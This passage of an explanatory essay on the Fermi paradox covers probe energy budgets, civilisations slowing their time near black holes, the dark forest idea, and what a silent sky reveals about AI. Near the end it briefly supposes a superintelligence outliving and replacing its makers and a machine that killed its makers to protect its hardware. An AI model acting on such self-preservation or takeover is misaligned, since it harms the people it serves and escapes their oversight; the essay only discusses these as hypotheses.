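His estimates make $c$ very small. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has about $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ joules of kinetic energy. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would provide one for each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. This takes an average of 1.4 megawatts, or about one part in 7 billion of the power available to a civilisation using $10^{16}$ watts. This leaves out the energy needed to build the probes, the losses in launching them and whatever is needed to stop them at the other end, but the share would still be small even if these multiplied it many times.

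The other side of the inequality is less certain. A system that wants only its own reward gains nothing from a copy of itself around another star, so $V$ might be zero for such a backup. It might also avoid making a distant copy because the copy could change over thousands of years and come back as a rival. Ivliev grants that what is rational depends on a civilisation's goals, but the argument needs only some civilisations to want backups.

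He concludes that no old civilisation within reach of the Solar System ever developed self-sustaining industry in space, because if one had, its probes would probably be here. That failure is the "filter" in his title. But he expects the probes to be small, inactive for long periods and hard to notice, which weakens the evidence from nobody having seen one. People have searched very few of the places where a dead 10-kilogram machine might be lying, such as the surfaces of asteroids.

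### Living in slow time

*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) considers civilisations that slow down their own time to travel. Somebody who crosses the galaxy at nearly the speed of light may age only a few years, but everyone at home will have been dead for millennia. The paper proposes moving the entire civilisation to where time passes more slowly, either on fast ships or in orbit around a very large black hole.

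For an orbit at radius $r$ around a black hole that isn't spinning, the slowdown is

$$\Gamma = \sqrt{\frac{r}{r - 3M}},$$

where $M$ is half the radius of the black hole. Time slows without limit as the orbit approaches $3M$. Around the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, people could tolerate a slowdown of about 100 before the difference in gravity between their heads and feet became uncomfortable. The orbit would then have to be about 1,900 kilometres outside a limit that is itself 19 million kilometres from the centre. Such orbits are unstable, so the ships would have to keep correcting their course, but Reiss and Feng calculate that this would take much less power than a Type II civilisation has.

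A full Type II civilisation could keep a fleet moving so fast that time on board would pass 10,000 times more slowly than outside. Crossing the galaxy would then take the travellers about nine years. As in Smart's hypothesis, civilisations may gather around black holes, but here their purpose is to reach more of the outside world.

But while one year passed on such a ship, a species elsewhere would have 10,000 years to become a threat, about as long as people took to get from the first farms to spacecraft. Fast ships are also easy to destroy, since even a small object would hit them with enormous energy. Reiss and Feng think this supports the "dark forest" hypothesis, in which civilisations stay silent, and may attack others first, because any stranger could become a threat. Such a civilisation would be quiet out of fear, so it would be a poor example of an advanced mind that leaves others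 alone.

### How little silence shows about AI

The silence fits at least four explanations about equally well: civilisations are rare, they die early, they expand quietly, or they withdraw. It counts only against loud expansion, so it can't raise the probability of withdrawal very much. Suppose the starting probabilities are 40% for rarity, 20% for early extinction, 10% for quiet expansion, 10% for withdrawal and 20% for loud expansion. If silence were impossible under loud expansion and certain under the other four, observing it would raise the probability of withdrawal from 10% to 12.5%.

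A quiet sky may not show that expanding civilisations are rare. In a model by Robin Hanson and colleagues, civilisations that expand quickly prevent new ones from arising in the places they take over, so people could exist only somewhere that no expanding civilisation had reached yet. If the expansion is nearly as fast as light, its first visible signs would arrive only shortly before the civilisation did. Most new civilisations would therefore see a quiet sky even in a universe with many expanding ones.

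The astronomer Michael Garrett has suggested that AI may destroy civilisations before they settle a second planet. This would explain the silent sky only if the AI also died or stayed at home, because a superintelligence that outlived its makers could expand in their place.

Astronomical evidence is even less useful for judging whether an inward-turning system would leave people alone. Suppose two machines each ran on the power of one planet, and one coexisted peacefully with its makers while the other had killed them to protect its hardware. Neither would give off enough waste heat for WISE to detect, and from a thousand light-years away both their stars would look ordinary.
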